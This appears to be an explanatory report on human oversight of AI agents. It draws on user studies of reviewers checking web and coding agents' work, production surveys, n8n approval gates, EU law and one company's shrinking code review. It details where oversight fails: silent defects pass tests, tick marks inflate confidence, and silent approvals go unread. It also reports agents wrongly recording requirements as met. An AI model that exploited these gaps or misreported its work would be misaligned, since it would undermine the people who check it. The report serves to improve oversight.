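Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, then tried three ways of summarising the record. They imagined returning to a finished task and having to decide whether the answer was right. The *flowchart* showed the agent's main actions in order. The *citation* summary was a short written justification with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots. The *specification* combined a checklist of requirements for a correct answer with a list of assumptions the agent had made, such as that the family would not want guest passes. The full record was always available beside the summary.

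| Summary | Correct verdicts on wrong answers | Correct verdicts on right answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 8.7 minutes |

Each summary was tested on different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. Participants' written explanations of their decisions are more informative. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable because it had visited a sensible website and taken steps they might have taken themselves. A flowchart shows this overall process well but hides mistakes within individual steps.

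Participants found it hard to relate the specification's checklist to what the agent had done. When using it, they went back to the full record eight times, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the citation version. On average, they liked the full record least of the four displays, but the eight people who also ranked the displays for checking the agent's work put the full record first.

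### Faster and more confident, but no more accurate

The final interface combined the full record with a specification. A green tick, yellow question mark or red cross showed whether each requirement was met, unknown or contradicted. Users could click a requirement or an assumption to go to the highlighted passage and screenshot behind it.

Twelve new participants judged eight answers each, four with the plain record and four with the new interface. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could use the web freely. The researchers prepared the checklists and highlights by hand from the agent's account, so the interface showed a tick even when the agent had wrongly recorded a requirement as met. The counts of caught and rejected answers below are calculated from the averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report.

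| | Plain record | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

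People found errors 15% faster with the new interface but did not find more of them. The slight gain in accuracy came entirely from two fewer false rejections.

The last two rows show why it matters that confidence rose and accuracy did not. With the plain record, people were noticeably less sure of the wrong answers they accepted than of the right ones, so a firm could have sent low-confidence results to a second reviewer. With the new interface, this difference disappeared, and confidence no longer helped identify which results needed a second review. A firm that compared the two interfaces on speed and staff confidence would choose the new one without noticing this loss.

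Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the ticks may be part of the reason. A tick based on the agent's mistaken account looks the same as any other. Participants also tended to check the parts where a mistake would be obvious, such as the arithmetic, and to miss errors elsewhere.

The sample was small (twelve people), and the 95% confidence intervals for the effects on speed, accuracy and overall confidence all include zero. Only the interval for the increase in confidence in wrongly accepted answers excludes zero, and only barely (0.85 standard deviations, interval 0.01 to 1.88). With nine intervals in the analysis, that result could be due to chance. In the larger coding experiment, confidence was also a poor guide.

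### Checks that could not have found the defect

Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people with at least basic Python skills complete six small programming tasks. In each task a coding agent wrote one function, and the participant could read it, edit it, run it or question the agent before handing it over. The code was correct in two tasks. In two others it failed the automatic checks, with a comment that pointed out the problem. The remaining two had a *silent defect*, meaning the code passed the checks but broke one of the stated requirements. The researchers warned all participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

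Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects. Their success depended heavily on the defect, but their confidence hardly did:

| What the function does | Silent defect | Fixed | Mean confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merges overlapping class times | Also merges classes that run back to back | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Builds class lists from check-ins | Drops members who attend a second class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
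| Reports each machine's current status | Keeps the first reading listed, not the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| Orders a waiting list | Keeps a member's first listed request, not the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
| Merges duplicate tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different when sorting | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Totals each member's charges | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect survived, participants rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

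In 65 of the 71 cases, they did more than run the required checks. But in 23 cases they only did something generic, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own code. To find the refund defect, for instance, someone had to enter a charge and an equal refund and see that the total was not zero. Neither the supplied example nor a sensible test of a cancelled charge would necessarily show this.

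In 40 cases participants tested something specific to the task, and 35 of those tests produced evidence of the defect. In five of these 35 cases they saw the evidence but did not understand it, and in four they understood it but failed to repair the code. They fixed the other 26, plus two more by reading and editing the code. In 34 of the 43 failures, nobody had produced any output that could have revealed the problem, so most of the difficulty lay in thinking of the right test.

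Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Part of that gap is probably the time it takes to repair a defect after finding it. They also spent a larger share of their time not typing when they succeeded (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. A manager who judged reviewers by their visible activity could reward the less successful ones.

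After three tasks, participants saw how well their solutions had done. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%, but their confidence stayed about the same. Practice may explain some of the increase, but the feedback probably helped. One participant began to suspect traps in the tasks and checked more thoroughly.

A visible failure may also make people more careful, but not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with failed checks, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

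### Automation bias, approval fatigue and loss of skill

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Participants in the final web study erred mostly in this direction. Across both interfaces, they accepted 22 of 48 wrong answers and rejected only 2 of 48 right ones. However, no group judged the same answers while believing a colleague had written them, so some of the imbalance may reflect errors that were hard to find, whoever made them.

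*Approval fatigue* sets in when people have to approve so many requests that they stop reading them closely. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the way agents now ask for permission encourages this. Theirs is a position paper, which draws on other people's research and on developers' accounts of their work, and it contains no measurements of its own. The coding experiment doesn't settle the matter either. Participants did better in the second half of the session, but they had just received feedback, and six short tasks are very different from weeks of approving requests. (Approvals without comment in code review, a possible sign of fatigue, come up in "A software company that doubled its pull requests".)

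In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge observed that the more a system does by itself, the less its operators practise the work and follow what is going on. They are then least prepared to step in when the system fails, which is when they are most needed. Mitchell and colleagues apply this to agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer".

Some of the evidence they cite comes from quite different studies. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, observed doctors at several medical centres. Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025), in *Your brain on ChatGPT*, recorded the brain activity of people writing essays. Both studies are relevant to what happens when people rely on AI, but neither tested how well people supervise an agent.

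Bainbridge argued that supervisors need to be skilled at the task themselves, and that supervising makes them lose that skill. The coding experiment supports the first claim, since beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. There was no evidence of lost skill, as people who had used agents more did neither better nor worse, but a gradual loss could easily go undetected in a single session with 36 people.

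Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Tired reviewers approve work they have not examined, developers treat the approvals as evidence of success, and training then favours agents whose output is easy to approve. This is a hypothesis about how agents will develop, but the final web study shows how the loop could start. Users were more confident with one interface but caught no more errors with it, so anyone judging by their confidence would have preferred that interface.

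They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, just as people learned to judge search results. They reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that people have to authorise while it is running. The improvement between rounds in the coding experiment suggests that people can adapt when somebody shows them what they missed. At work, that feedback may never come, or may come only months later, when a customer complains about a missing refund.

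### What might help

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found four kinds of oversight work: setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, watching it run, and reviewing the result. The final web study tested only the review of finished work, and the coding experiment tested mostly that. According to Mitchell and colleagues, the interviewed developers also took shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests, an assumption that lets silent defects through.

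#### Stated assumptions

Participants in the web studies liked to see the agent's assumptions, and some used them to find errors. But the only controlled test combined a list of assumptions with ticks, highlights and links, so it doesn't isolate the list's effect. The researchers also wrote the lists by hand, and an agent that writes its own may leave out the assumption that matters. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces AgentMonBench, a benchmark for software that does this job. It tests whether a monitor can find important choices that an agent made during a long run without telling the user, and whether it can point to evidence the user can check.

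An independent monitor may catch more errors than a person. Wang and colleagues used an AI annotator to label 95 failed runs, and it labeled 70 as ones where an independent monitor reading the evidence could have caught the error, and 31 as ones where human review could have. These labels are based on old logs, and nobody reran the tasks with either control in place.

#### Previews of consequences

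A person who approves one step often can't tell what it will lead to. *From Control to Foresight* (He and Lim, 2026) proposes that agents simulate several possible futures before the person decides. In its example, an agent wants to book a cheap flight with a one-hour connection. The preview shows a 30% risk of delay and offers a later flight for $50 more with no such risk. The proposal has not been tested with users. He and Lim point out that a model's predictions may be invented or too optimistic and that comparing several futures takes effort. A precise but wrong risk estimate might also give people false confidence, as the ticks in the final web study may have done.

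#### Fewer and better-placed approvals

Mitchell and colleagues recommend letting an agent act freely within set limits, grouping related actions into one review, leaving routine checks to software, and asking for approval before consequential steps. Neither of the user-study papers varied the number or timing of approvals. Participants in the first web study wanted the agent to ask them more questions, preferably all in one interruption. They could only accept or reject the agent's requests for approval, and wanted to be able to suggest an alternative. *Comparing human oversight strategies for computer-use agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of supervising agents that operate a computer.

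An approval step can also require the person to think before seeing the agent's suggestion. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested such *cognitive forcing functions* in AI-assisted decisions and found that they can reduce overreliance, although people may like the system less. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) have since compared several of them in an experiment on AI-assisted writing. Before looking at any test results, a code reviewer could write down one case in which the code might fail. Dissanayake and colleagues did not try this, but it would address the most common failure in their coding experiment, which was that people never thought of the right test.

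#### Seeded errors

A firm can also plant known errors in an agent's output and count how many its reviewers catch. Airport security already does something similar by projecting images of threats into X-rays of baggage. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that missed errors could prompt a break, a change of duties or more training. They warn that firms could use the results for workplace surveillance, and that staff may start working to improve their scores.

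The coding experiment tested people with planted errors, and they did better after they saw their results. Results from a similar test at work would be hard to interpret. Catch rates in the experiment ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the defect, so performance on planted errors is a poor guide to performance on real ones unless the two are similar in kind and difficulty. One reviewer's score would also be imprecise, since someone who catches 10 of 20 planted errors could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 30% to 70%.

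### Minutes, not hours

All of these tasks were short. Participants in the final web study took less than four minutes per answer on average, and those in the coding experiment took six to ten minutes per task. Neither paper tested how well people check work that would take a person hours or days.

On a short task, people can check the agent by redoing the work. Many participants in the final web study did this, which may have hidden some of the difference between the two interfaces. The employee in the invoice example can't spend eight hours rebuilding the download page to check the agents' work. She may also be tired by the time she reaches the important part of the code. Catch rates would therefore probably be lower on long tasks.

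In other respects, the employee is better placed than the participants. She knows the product, can come back to it the next day, and can ask a colleague to look as well. The participants didn't know the code and had little reason to care about it. One participant described the tasks as low-stakes and said they would check more in serious work.

The experiments also do not establish how checking time grows with task length, which largely determines how many agents one person can supervise. To measure this, researchers would need to give the same reviewers work of different lengths and record their time and the errors they miss. They would need to vary length independently of error type, because in the coding experiment the type alone changed the number of people who fixed a defect from one in twelve to nine in twelve.

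## Agents in business use: how often a person checks

Researchers asked people to check the agent's work in the experiments, but firms decide for themselves when a person checks. Two studies of their practices seem to disagree. In a survey of agents that firms already use or are piloting, 68% of the systems run for at most ten steps before they need user input. In a collection of 6,003 automation workflows, only 2.78% have an identifiable human step between a language model's output and an outside action.

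### A survey of working systems

Between April and November 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents (*Measuring Agents in Production*, 2026). They first interviewed teams at large technology companies in their own professional network, then teams in other industries and at start-ups. The teams' agents did jobs such as processing insurance claims, answering staff questions about software and diagnosing outages. The researchers distributed the survey through agent events, an online course and social media. The main results cover only the 86 responses that described a system in production or in a pilot. Respondents who had worked on several systems described one, either the most familiar or the most developed.

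The sample is therefore skewed towards people who go to agent events and towards systems that worked well enough to launch. Pan and colleagues ask readers to treat the results as evidence of how practitioners work, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

Sixty people answered the question about steps. 47% chose "four or fewer" and about a fifth chose "ten or fewer", which together make the 68%. Even if the sample were random, a group this small would leave a range of roughly 56% to 79%. The question asked how many "steps or cycles" can run until the system needs user input. A step might be a database lookup or a page of writing, so ten steps can't be converted into a task length. The "user" could also be another program, as it was for 8% of the systems. A system can also need input without anyone checking its work. For example, a customer-service agent that looks up an order,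 answers, and waits for the next question needs input after a few steps, even if nobody has verified its answer.

The survey's other well-known figure, that 74% rely on human evaluation, comes from a question that asked 31 people to tick every method that gave them confidence in their system's quality. Of these, 23 ticked a human method, such as expert review or red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. So most teams use human judgement somewhere, but the figure doesn't measure how many results a person reads. Pan and colleagues describe human evaluation as the primary method, although the question did not ask which method mattered most. The interviews show more clearly how people check agents' work. In one company, for example, an agent recommends repairs to live systems and engineers decide whether to carry them out.

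### Why builders keep runs short

Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams set the order of work in advance. The insurance agent always looks up the patient's coverage, then checks whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. It works through each step on its own but cannot set new goals.

The teams said they limited their agents because more complex tasks produce more errors and an agent that makes its own plan may choose a different one each time. Errors also compound over a run. If each step is 95% reliable, a ten-step run succeeds 60% of the time and a forty-step run 13%. Some teams also mentioned delay, but it can't be the main reason for most, since two-thirds of the surveyed systems can take minutes or longer to respond and only 15% of respondents called delay a serious obstacle.

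Mistakes outside software can also take a long time to surface. A coding agent can compile its code and run tests within minutes, but the insurance team may learn of an error only when the firm loses money or a patient's approval is late, so an expert who reads the result is the only early check. Only one of the 20 teams lets its agent explore freely. That agent moves code to newer versions of Spark, a data-processing system, and works in an isolated copy of the system, where automatic tests check the changes before they go live. This single case is weak evidence, but it suggests that builders allow longer runs when they can detect failure with little effort.

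Prototypes and research systems in the survey were more likely than deployed ones to run for tens of steps or without a limit. Pan and colleagues take this as a sign that builders tighten the limits before launch. But the survey did not follow individual systems over time, so perhaps the long-running prototypes never launched.

With short runs, a person checks the work while it is still in progress. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this is necessary because people who review only the finished output cannot reliably catch an agent's errors. But short runs also limit how many agents one person can supervise. If an agent works for five minutes between checks and each check takes two minutes, that number, N, is 3.5, and a more capable model won't raise it unless the builders let the model run longer. This limit hardly matters for many of these businesses, because about half of the surveyed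 systems serve the firm's own employees. A nurse who uses an agent to prepare her insurance requests, for example, doesn't need to run ten agents.

### Sending doubtful results to experts

Some firms have too many results for experts to read them all. The insurance team and a team that supports cloud engineers use a second language model, a *judge*, to score its confidence in each response. Experts read the low-confidence responses and a random sample of the rest.

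Suppose an agent produces 1,000 results and 100 are wrong. The judge marks 200 as doubtful, including 70 of the wrong ones. Experts read those 200 and a random 5% of the other 800, or 240 in total. If they catch 54% of the errors they see, as people did in the final web study, they find about 39. They would find 54 by reading all 1,000, so reading about a quarter of the results finds about 70% as many errors as reading them all.

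The random sample corrects almost no errors. Its purpose is to show whether the judge's confidence is justified, and with only 40 results per batch it does so slowly. The 800 confident results contain 30 errors, and there is a 44% chance that the experts find none of them in the sample. If the judge gets worse and lets 60 errors through, that chance is still 19%. The firm would have to combine samples from many batches to notice the change. Even then, the measured error rate would be about half the true rate, because experts miss errors too.

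As with any checking agent, the gain shrinks if the judge tends to miss the same mistakes as the agent. (Research systems that select results for checking come up in "Rewriting Bun: automatic checks in place of reading the code".)

### Approval steps in 6,003 workflows

n8n is an open-source platform on which people automate work by connecting apps and AI models in a diagram. Users publish their diagrams as templates. Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*, collected 6,003 templates that include a language model. Each is a file that lists the *nodes*, such as "ask the model" or "send an e-mail", and the connections between them.

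Their program started at every language-model node and followed the connections for up to six hops. It recorded whether the model's output could reach an outside action, such as sending a message or updating a database, and what lay between them. A node counted as human control only if it was an approval type or contained an explicit phrase such as "wait for approval"; the word "review" alone was not enough.

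| What happens to the model's output | Workflows | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches an action through rules, parsing or automatic checks | 2,509 | 41.8% |
| Reaches an action with no check in between | 1,592 | 26.5% |
| Reaches no outside action | 1,363 | 22.7% |
| Reaches an action through a person | 167 | 2.8% |
| The program could not trace it | 372 | 6.2% |

Workflows that never act on the outside world have less need for approval. Excluding those and the untraceable ones leaves 4,268 workflows, of which 167 (3.9%) have a human step. This share may still overstate human oversight in one respect, because it includes any workflow with an approval step on at least one path.

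The count is too low in other ways. One template checks a Gmail account every 15 minutes, sorts the new messages and saves draft replies. It has no approval node, yet nobody receives a reply until the account's owner opens and sends the draft. The program also counts a message posted to Slack, a workplace chat service, as an outside action, even if the only reader is the person meant to check the result.

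Readers cannot tell from a template how people use it. It may run thousands of times a day or never, and many public templates are tutorials or demonstrations. A firm that adopts one can add or remove an approval step.

### A workflow with an approval gate

Tang and colleagues describe a template, "Production AI Playbook: Human Oversight", built around an approval step. Someone submits a form, and a model improves the text. The workflow then sends the new version to an approver by Slack or e-mail and waits for an answer. It publishes the text if the approver accepts it and follows a separate branch if the approver rejects it. If no answer comes in time, the request goes to a manager.

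The branch for late answers is easy to leave out. Without it, a request could wait forever, or the designer might let the workflow publish whenever nobody objects. But if the approver gets 50 requests a day and ignores one in five, the branch gives the manager ten more decisions to make, probably with less knowledge of the text. The gate ensures that somebody clicked before publication but not that they read the text, and approval fatigue makes reading less likely as requests pile up.

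Another template involves a person only in unclear cases. Someone uploads an invoice to Slack, software turns the image into text, and Anthropic's Claude extracts the supplier and the amounts. Ordinary code then repairs the formatting, looks for duplicates, and compares the invoice with a database. When the comparison is ambiguous, the workflow prompts a person on Slack to mark the invoice as paid, mark it as unpaid, or archive it. This takes much less attention than approving every invoice, but the checks only look for malformed, duplicate or conflicting data. If the software misreads 1,800 as 1,300 on an invoice from a new supplier, the amount is well formed and the database may not contradict it, so the workflow may not prompt anyone to review it.

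### How both figures can be right

The Gmail template could count as closely supervised in the survey and as unsupervised in the n8n study. It takes a few steps and then depends on a person to send the draft, so its builder could truthfully tick "four or fewer" or "ten or fewer" in the survey. The n8n program detects no approval node in the file. The survey measures how far a system can run before it needs its user, whereas the n8n study records whether the file contains an explicit human step before an action. A firm could therefore score high for supervision on the first measure and low on the second with no change in how its staff work.

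The two groups of systems also come from different kinds of developers. The survey covers professional teams, some with over a million daily users, who have to answer for mistakes, while anyone can publish an n8n template.

Neither figure measures the share of results that a person checks. A 2026 survey of large enterprises by the software vendor Dynatrace comes closer. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) cites the survey as finding that people verify 69% of the decisions that agents make. This figure is second-hand, comes from a company that sells monitoring software, and doesn't show how carefully people verify.

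### The legal duty in the EU

The EU's AI Act will require human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. Their makers must design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, monitor them, interpret their output, override or stop them, and stay aware of automation bias (European Commission, *Article 14*). Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it (European Commission, *Article 26*). The law does not set a maximum run length or require a person to approve every result, but two people must separately confirm a remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. High-risk uses include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026), so an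 agent that ranks job applicants probably falls under Article 14, and one that writes code for an invoice page probably does not. In July 2026 the EU postponed these rules, partly because technical standards were late (European Parliament and Council, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products (European Commission, *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*).

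### Have runs become longer?

The production survey closed in October 2025, when the interviewed teams were using models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3. The 68% figure may well be out of date, because time horizons have since grown severalfold and no later survey seems to have repeated the question about steps.

Better models remove only some of the reasons for short runs. They make fewer errors per step, but the insurance team will still learn about a bad decision only from its consequences. Firms may also be slow to switch. One interviewed team kept old models running because a newer one broke workflows its engineers had tuned to the old ones. Pan and colleagues suggest that human involvement could last as a deliberate design choice rather than being a temporary limit.

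If runs do lengthen, people will have to check differently. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that nobody can approve each action in a long chain. It recommends that people make decisions at set points, chosen by how risky and reversible an action is, and review actions in batches. It would let firms relax the approvals once an agent has proved reliable, but that judgment depends on how well reviewers measure reliability. If an agent gets 90% of its results right and reviewers catch 54% of its errors, its recorded success rate will be nearly 95%. A firm that required 94% before loosening its checks would then loosen them too early.

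## A software company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses the company's records from January 2024 to April 2026, covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. The company reached its target in the tenth month. By then it was labelling about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored, and about a third of all pull requests got no human review.

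The anonymous company sells an online customer-support platform to businesses. It put no limit on the use of AI tools and encouraged staff to experiment, so He and colleagues treat its gains as an upper bound for other firms.

### Comparing developers with their earlier selves

He et al. compared each developer's monthly output before and after their first recorded use of Cursor or Claude Code, the company's two coding tools. They then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed. Simply comparing AI users with non-users would be misleading because the early users were already opening far more pull requests than their colleagues before they tried AI.

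Suppose a developer opens 20 pull requests a month, starts using Claude Code, and then opens 26, which is 30% more. Over the same months, colleagues who don't use AI go from 20 to 22, perhaps because the order puts pressure on them too. Dividing 1.3 by 1.1 leaves a rise of about 18% that goes with the AI. Economists call this method *difference-in-differences*. As an equation, it is

log(y) = a + m + βA + error

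Here y is the number of pull requests a developer opens in a month, a is her usual level, and m accounts for whatever affected everyone that month. A is 1 in months when she uses AI and 0 otherwise, so using AI multiplies her monthly pull requests by e^β. The estimates come from the 564 developers who were active in at least three months. According to the usage logs, 451 of them used the tools and 113 never did.

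### A 12% jump and a slow climb

The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Very little changed when the order went out. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising as they used it more.

He and colleagues separated the jump from the climb by adding a term for the number of AI-written lines each developer had accumulated by the previous month. Their main estimate is that, at the usage levels of April 2026, the jump and the climb together bring output to 1.46 times what it would be without AI. Following developers month by month from their first use gives higher estimates of 1.51 times after three months, 1.55 after six and 1.99 after nine. But this second calculation doesn't fully remove the effects of other changes in each calendar month, so it includes some of the steep company-wide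 rise in early 2026.

Developers were not randomly assigned to use AI, which limits what we can conclude about cause. Their output was flat before they started, but a developer who began a busy new project and first opened Claude Code in the same month would still look as if the tool had made her faster. The climb is even less certain, because developers who ship more code also accumulate more AI-written lines. Two stricter methods, which compare each developer only with people who have not started yet, put the average effect at 14% and 18%, neither of which is statistically significant at the 5% level. He et al. think these methods understate a gain that grows over time. They are confident that AI raised output, but not about how much.

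They also couldn't tell whether developers were getting better at using AI or the models were improving. When they tested for a jump after each major model release, they included a fake release in August 2025, when no new model came out. Its estimated effect was as large as that of some real releases. Of the 113 developers who supposedly never used AI, 36 had opened at least one pull request that the company labelled as AI-authored, which probably makes the estimates too low.

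Developers do not seem to have responded to the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. They worked about one more day a month, which accounts for at most a fifth of the gain. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, so each pull request cost over ten times as much in AI use. Using AI raised output by 44% in repositories (each project's store of code) created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, a gain not clearly different from zero.

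### An earlier trial that found a slowdown

The weak result in older code fits a trial that METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The confidence interval ran from 2% to 39%, so the AI tools of that time probably did slow these developers down.

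METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. It estimates that returning developers finished tasks in 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more, and that new recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Because both intervals include zero, AI may have made no difference to either group's speed.

Developers also kept some of the most informative tasks out of the follow-up. *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, by a participant in the first trial, explains that he held back important or daunting tasks because he might have been randomly assigned to do them without AI. If many developers do this, the trial contains mainly the tasks on which AI helps least. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026), METR calls the new data an unreliable signal. It concludes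 that AI was probably speeding developers up by late 2025, but it cannot say by how much, and it is redesigning the study. The 19% slowdown is therefore a poor guide to agents in 2026, and the follow-up doesn't provide a reliable replacement figure.

### Twice as many reviews per person

Pull requests at He and colleagues' company rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of human reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each had about twice as many to handle. The company covered the extra pull requests mainly with automated review. The share of pull requests that an AI reviewer commented on rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share with any human review fell from 89% to 68%.

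The human review that remained also became less thorough. He and colleagues distinguish reviews in which a person wrote at least one comment from *silent approvals*, in which a person only clicked to approve. The first two columns of the table come from their figures, with silent approvals as the remainder. The last two columns convert the shares into counts, scaled to 100 pull requests in early 2025 and 310 in April 2026.

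| Human review | Share before | Share by April 2026 | Number before | Number by April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one written comment | 39% | 21% | 39 | 65 |
| Silent approval | 50% | 47% | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11% | 32% | 11 | 99 |

The oversight burden grew even though people reviewed a smaller share of pull requests. They commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before and approved nearly three times as many without comment. They still fell behind, and nine times as many pull requests went without any human review.

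Reviewers approved most of their extra pull requests without comment. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. This may be approval fatigue, or it may be sensible triage if reviewers read everything and comment only where it matters, or if they trust the AI reviewer with the small things. Nobody measured how long reviewers spent, so the records can't distinguish a careful reading that found no problems from an approval without reading. If each reviewer spent the same total time as before, the time per pull request halved. Since the typical pull request was also 1.7 times as long, the time per changed line would have dropped to a little over a quarter of its earlier level.

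He and colleagues also compared AI-labelled pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the order, the labelled ones took 20% longer from the first human review to the end and drew 9% more human comments. They did not go through more rounds of revision, so the delay probably comes from reviewers having more to think about or less time to return to each pull request, not from authors redoing the work.

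Across the company, the slowest tenth of pull requests took at least 66 hours at the worst point, and then delays shortened in early 2026. For pull requests on which a person commented, the equivalent figure was about 63 hours before the rise, 114 at its peak, and still 73 in 2026. The commented reviews never got back to their old speed. The average improved because fewer pull requests went through them, and late in the period the company began to let some through on AI review and automatic approval. (Teams that drop human code review altogether are a subject for "Rewriting Bun: automatic checks in place of reading the code".)

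All these figures leave out checking by the developer who ran the agent, because that developer counts as the author and He and colleagues count only reviews by somebody else. In the invoice job, the employee could read every line before opening the pull request, and the records would still show no human review. The company's only certain loss is therefore review by a second person.

### Was the lighter review enough?

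A *revert* is a pull request that undoes an earlier one, usually because the earlier one broke something. Reverts fell slightly as a share of the company's pull requests while human review became lighter. The lighter review may have been enough, either because the old reviews had caught few serious defects or because AI reviewers now catch them. It may also have caused harm that doesn't lead to a revert.

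Some evidence favours the first explanation. Reverts per developer grew to 1.4 times their earlier number, while pull requests overall grew to 1.8 times. He and colleagues also checked whether developers soon had to repair their AI-labelled work. Within a week of merging an AI-labelled pull request, developers opened a bug fix in the same repository 5.3 percentage points more often than after merging other pull requests. But they also opened a new feature 4.8 points more often, so the extra bug fixes seem to reflect more activity in general rather than a greater need for repairs.

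However, that second test is weak evidence about the effects of lighter review. It compares AI-labelled pull requests with others from the same period, and both kinds were about equally likely to get a human review. If lighter review let more defects through in both, the test would show no difference. It also misses defects that a colleague fixed or that were found after two weeks, the longest gap it covers.

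The revert rate compares a period of heavier review with one of lighter review, but it is not sensitive enough to detect a modest rise in defects. If the invoice page went live and dropped every invoice dated 29 February, somebody would correct the dates in another pull request rather than remove a page that customers use, so no revert would appear. Reverts initially made up only about 3% of the company's pull requests, judging by the numbers of other types. If thinner review let through two more defects per hundred pull requests, and engineers reverted one in ten of those, the revert rate would rise by 0.2 percentage points. A change that small would be easy to miss, particularly while the number of pull requests was tripling.

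Bug fixes are a better place to look for this kind of harm. They grew faster than anything else, to 2.6 times their old number per developer, compared with 2.1 times for new features. He and colleagues had no access to the company's issue tracker, so they can't say whether the extra fixes repaired new AI-written code or old defects that nobody had found time for. Part of the increase could come from AI making it easier to clear a backlog, or from AI tools writing clearer titles, which make fixes easier to count.

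The revert figures make it unlikely that lighter review led to many failures that engineers noticed and undid. They don't show that lighter review was enough, and the growth in bug fixes is a reason for doubt. To find out, the company could assign some pull requests at random to a full human review and count the defects that turn up in each group over the following year. It would also need to track the total number of defects, because even if the share of defective pull requests stayed the same, three times as many pull requests would mean three times as many defects to repair.

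Automated reviewers are not equivalent to human reviewers either. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) examined 278,790 review conversations about specific blocks of changed code in 300 open-source projects. When reviewers proposed replacement code, developers adopted 56.5% of the suggestions from people and 16.6% of those from AI agents. The lower rate is partly to be expected because AI agents made over three times as many suggestions. Adoption is also an imperfect measure of quality, since a developer can ignore a good suggestion. But over 95% of the AI comments were about improving the code or finding defects, while people also asked why a change was there at all, which could reveal that an agent had solved the wrong problem.

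### Who reviews agents' work in public code

Studies of public code can show whether this company is unusual, although the meaning of "reviewed" varies between them. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by agents in popular GitHub projects. It found no recorded review for 61% of the pull requests and human comments on only 16%.

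Much of this pattern comes from the projects themselves, so it isn't good evidence that people approve agents' work without checking it. In repositories that had pull requests from both agents and people, somebody commented on 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the human ones. But about a quarter of human comments on agents' pull requests told an agent to do something, such as rerun a test or fix a formatting error, compared with under 2% on human pull requests. These commands are interventions that take up a person's time, but they don't show that anybody evaluated the code.

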